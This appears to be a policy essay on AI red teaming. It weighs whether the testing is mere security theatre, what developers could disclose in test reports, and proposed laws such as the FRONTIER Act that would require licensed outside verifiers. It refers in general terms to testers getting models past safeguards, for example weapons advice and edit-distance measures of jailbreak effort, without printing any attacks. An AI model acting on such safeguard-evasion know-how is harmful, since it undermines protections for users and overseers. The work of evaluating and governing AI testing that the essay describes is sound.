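Campaign groups and news organisations have published harsh results about chatbots for years despite restrictive terms. But they may have lawyers and several accounts, while a doctoral student could lose access to the one tool their thesis depends on.

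### Is red teaming security theatre?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues warned in 2024 that red teaming could become security theatre. They based this partly on tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Claude, and on the public event at DEF CON. All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision not to release a model. Feffer and Sinha noted that conflicting interests may mean a company's own staff never recommend withholding a model, while outsiders who might recommend it usually cannot enforce it.

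A company that releases a model after a test finds faults may have fixed them first, so the release alone does not show that the test was just for appearances. But readers often could not check. Only three of the six exercises produced public examples of harmful behaviour, none gave its full cost, and companies had no standard way to report whether their fixes worked. A company could also use the term "red teaming" for very different amounts of work. Two of the expert exercises lasted six or seven months, while crowdworkers and members of the public typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task.

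Feffer and Sinha also found evidence against the charge. In all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They chose the cases from public reports, so the sample may not represent what companies do in private. More recent examples are also better. SecureBio and Amazon both reported a fault, a change to the model and a second test, which is hard to dismiss as done for show.

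The criticism remains fair when a company treats holding a test as proof of safety. CSET notes that people often hear "we will red-team this model" as a promise that the model will be safe, although red teaming only tries to measure safety. Even a sincere exercise can miss the harm that matters most. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current efforts focus too narrowly on technical weaknesses in models.

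### The case for keeping details private

Developers can reply that publishing the details would help attackers and reveal trade secrets. Publishing a prompt that reliably gets weapons advice from a model does risk helping attackers, especially before the company has fixed the fault. Feffer and Sinha accept that evaluators may not want to inspire attackers, and add that a complete record could overwhelm readers.

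But this reply does not justify withholding everything. Anthropic published its 2022 crowdworkers' attacks so that others could use them for testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" about red teaming and responded with case studies from the company's own products. Neither publication revealed everything the company knew. Even if publishing a particular attack would be dangerous, a company could report that six virologists spent 200 hours on a test without helping a terrorist much.

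### What developers could safely disclose

Several groups have proposed lists of what a test report should contain. Ahmad and colleagues suggest the version of the model, the dates, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds and selected examples that influenced decisions. Feffer and Sinha's longer list of questions also covers costs, the testers' incentives, what counted as success and who was responsible for fixing the problems. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* summarises the company's more recent advice, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), as a call to disclose the system, the tools it could use, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results.

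Most of these details carry little risk, but some depend on timing.

| Detail | Why readers need it | Risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of experts | To judge whether anyone could recognise a wrong or dangerous answer | Low, if experts can remain anonymous |
| Hours and cost | To judge how hard the testers tried | Low |
| Model version and active safeguards | To know whether the result applies to the public product | Low |
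| Topics tested | To see which harms the experts considered | Low, if the descriptions are broad |
| Important topics left untested | To avoid false reassurance | Higher, because attackers may look there first |
| Number and severity of findings | To judge how serious the problems were | Low after a fix, higher before one |
| Fixes and results of a second test | To know whether the testing achieved anything | Low, if the report leaves out the method of attack |

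A company could write in its system card, for example, that four election officials from three states spent 60 hours testing a named version of its model with web search switched on. It could add that the officials found nine wrong answers, including two that could have made someone lose their vote. It could then report that it fixed eight of them and that the officials checked all nine again. This invented example takes three sentences and reveals nothing useful to an attacker, but readers could judge the testing from it far better than from the words "we consulted external experts".

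Testing time matters most when testers find nothing, because three months of failed attempts is far more reassuring than one afternoon. Severity ratings also need a short explanation, because one developer may rate a problem "medium" that another would rate "high".

Deciding what to publish is hardest for topics that nobody has tested. Feffer and Sinha want companies to identify significant risks that testers knowingly left out, and readers need to know if nobody tested for grooming. A detailed list of gaps in weapons testing would be more dangerous to publish. A company could give that list to a government institute and publish only the broad subject, or wait to publish the list until experts had tested those gaps.

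CSET's workshop found support for more openness among participants from universities, government and industry. It recommended that a body such as NIST collect and publish good testing practices, and that companies repeatedly test whole products, including their connections to other services. It also suggested measuring how much testers had to change a request to get past each version's safeguards. One such measure, edit distance, counts the character or word changes needed to turn one text into another. If the average rises from three words to 30, the newer safeguards are probably stronger, although software can make 30 changes almost as easily as three. A company could publish these averages without the requests themselves.

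Such reports would still depend on the company's honesty. An outside tester could confirm the main facts in a sentence or two, if its contract allowed it.

### Legal duties to use outside evaluators

Companies have little commercial reason to publish embarrassing results. CSET considered making them liable for harm their models cause, which could encourage more thorough testing. But the harm from an AI system's output is hard to quantify, and liability would not necessarily make companies more open about their tests. CSET thought narrower laws, such as those protecting children, might be easier to pass.

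Some rules now require outside testing or audits. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI generally requires companies that sign it to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law's safety requirements, as Charnock and colleagues explain. An auditor in Illinois could confirm that a company had followed its published safety plan without testing the model.

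The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It builds on Illinois's audit requirement, which an earlier draft had proposed to expand, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer. Large developers would need an annual audit of their compliance and would publish the report with sensitive parts removed. The largest, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess whether their safety measures were adequate. The compliance auditor would have to show basic competence but would not need a licence, the Foundation for American Innovation notes.

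The licensed organisation could see unredacted records at any time. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or release, initially for up to 45 days. Outside testers still couldn't block a release, but they could report directly to an official who can, which would address one of Feffer and Sinha's main criticisms.

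The Act defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and involves weapons, serious crimes by an AI system or loss of control. The Act would therefore create work for virologists and cybersecurity specialists, but not for election officials or child protection analysts. If a model gave voters the wrong deadline, that would not count as a catastrophic risk, however many people it misled. The Act would stop states from adding their own duties on frontier auditing but preserve their laws protecting minors, so states could probably still require child safety tests.

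LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does too little to establish the office that would license verifiers.

In September, senators were working on a separate bill that would let the government block unsafe models, but they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September. Another Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell released her own principles, which include a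 federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), groups including Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports called for mandatory, independent audits against standards set by the government. They argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. The history of outside testing supports their argument, since developers have mostly chosen the testers, the access and the terms of publication.

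### Should testers need a licence?

Certification would help most where testing is dangerous. Someone who examines a model without biological safeguards should know how to protect the findings, and a developer needs a reliable way to tell a researcher from an impostor. A common standard could also help readers judge what a company means by "expert", a word companies now use for people with very different skills. A company would also find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result from a tester whose competence the government had already checked.

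A licence would not guarantee independence. Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would hire its own verifier. There are few such developers, so a verifier with two of them as clients could lose half its income by offending one. The Act would require the Government Accountability Office to report on verifiers' independence every year. These reports would be useful, but they might reveal a problem only after it had affected several assessments. It would be safer for the government to assign verifiers and collect the fees.

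The greater danger is that certification would exclude people whose knowledge is local or unusual. A county election official is unlikely to apply for a federal licence to spend a weekend testing chatbots, and a small charity may not be able to afford secure offices or an audit of its procedures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls broad demographic, institutional and disciplinary diversity vital for finding blind spots. If regulators based the licence on current practice, they might test applicants' skill at attacking software but not their knowledge of grooming or voting law.

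The FRONTIER Act offers a partial solution by letting licensed verifiers subcontract specialist work. A verifier could hire a virologist for a week, and the virologist wouldn't need a licence. But the verifier would choose the specialists and remain fully responsible for their work, so it might prefer familiar firms to an outspoken charity. The specialists might also need its permission to publish.

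A licence requirement would make more sense for access to dangerous versions of a model than for testing in general. Anyone should be able to ask a public chatbot when voter registration closes and publish the answer. The summary of the FRONTIER Act contains no ban on such testing, but companies could still close an unlicensed tester's account. If Congress creates licensed verifiers, it should also protect good-faith researchers without a licence.
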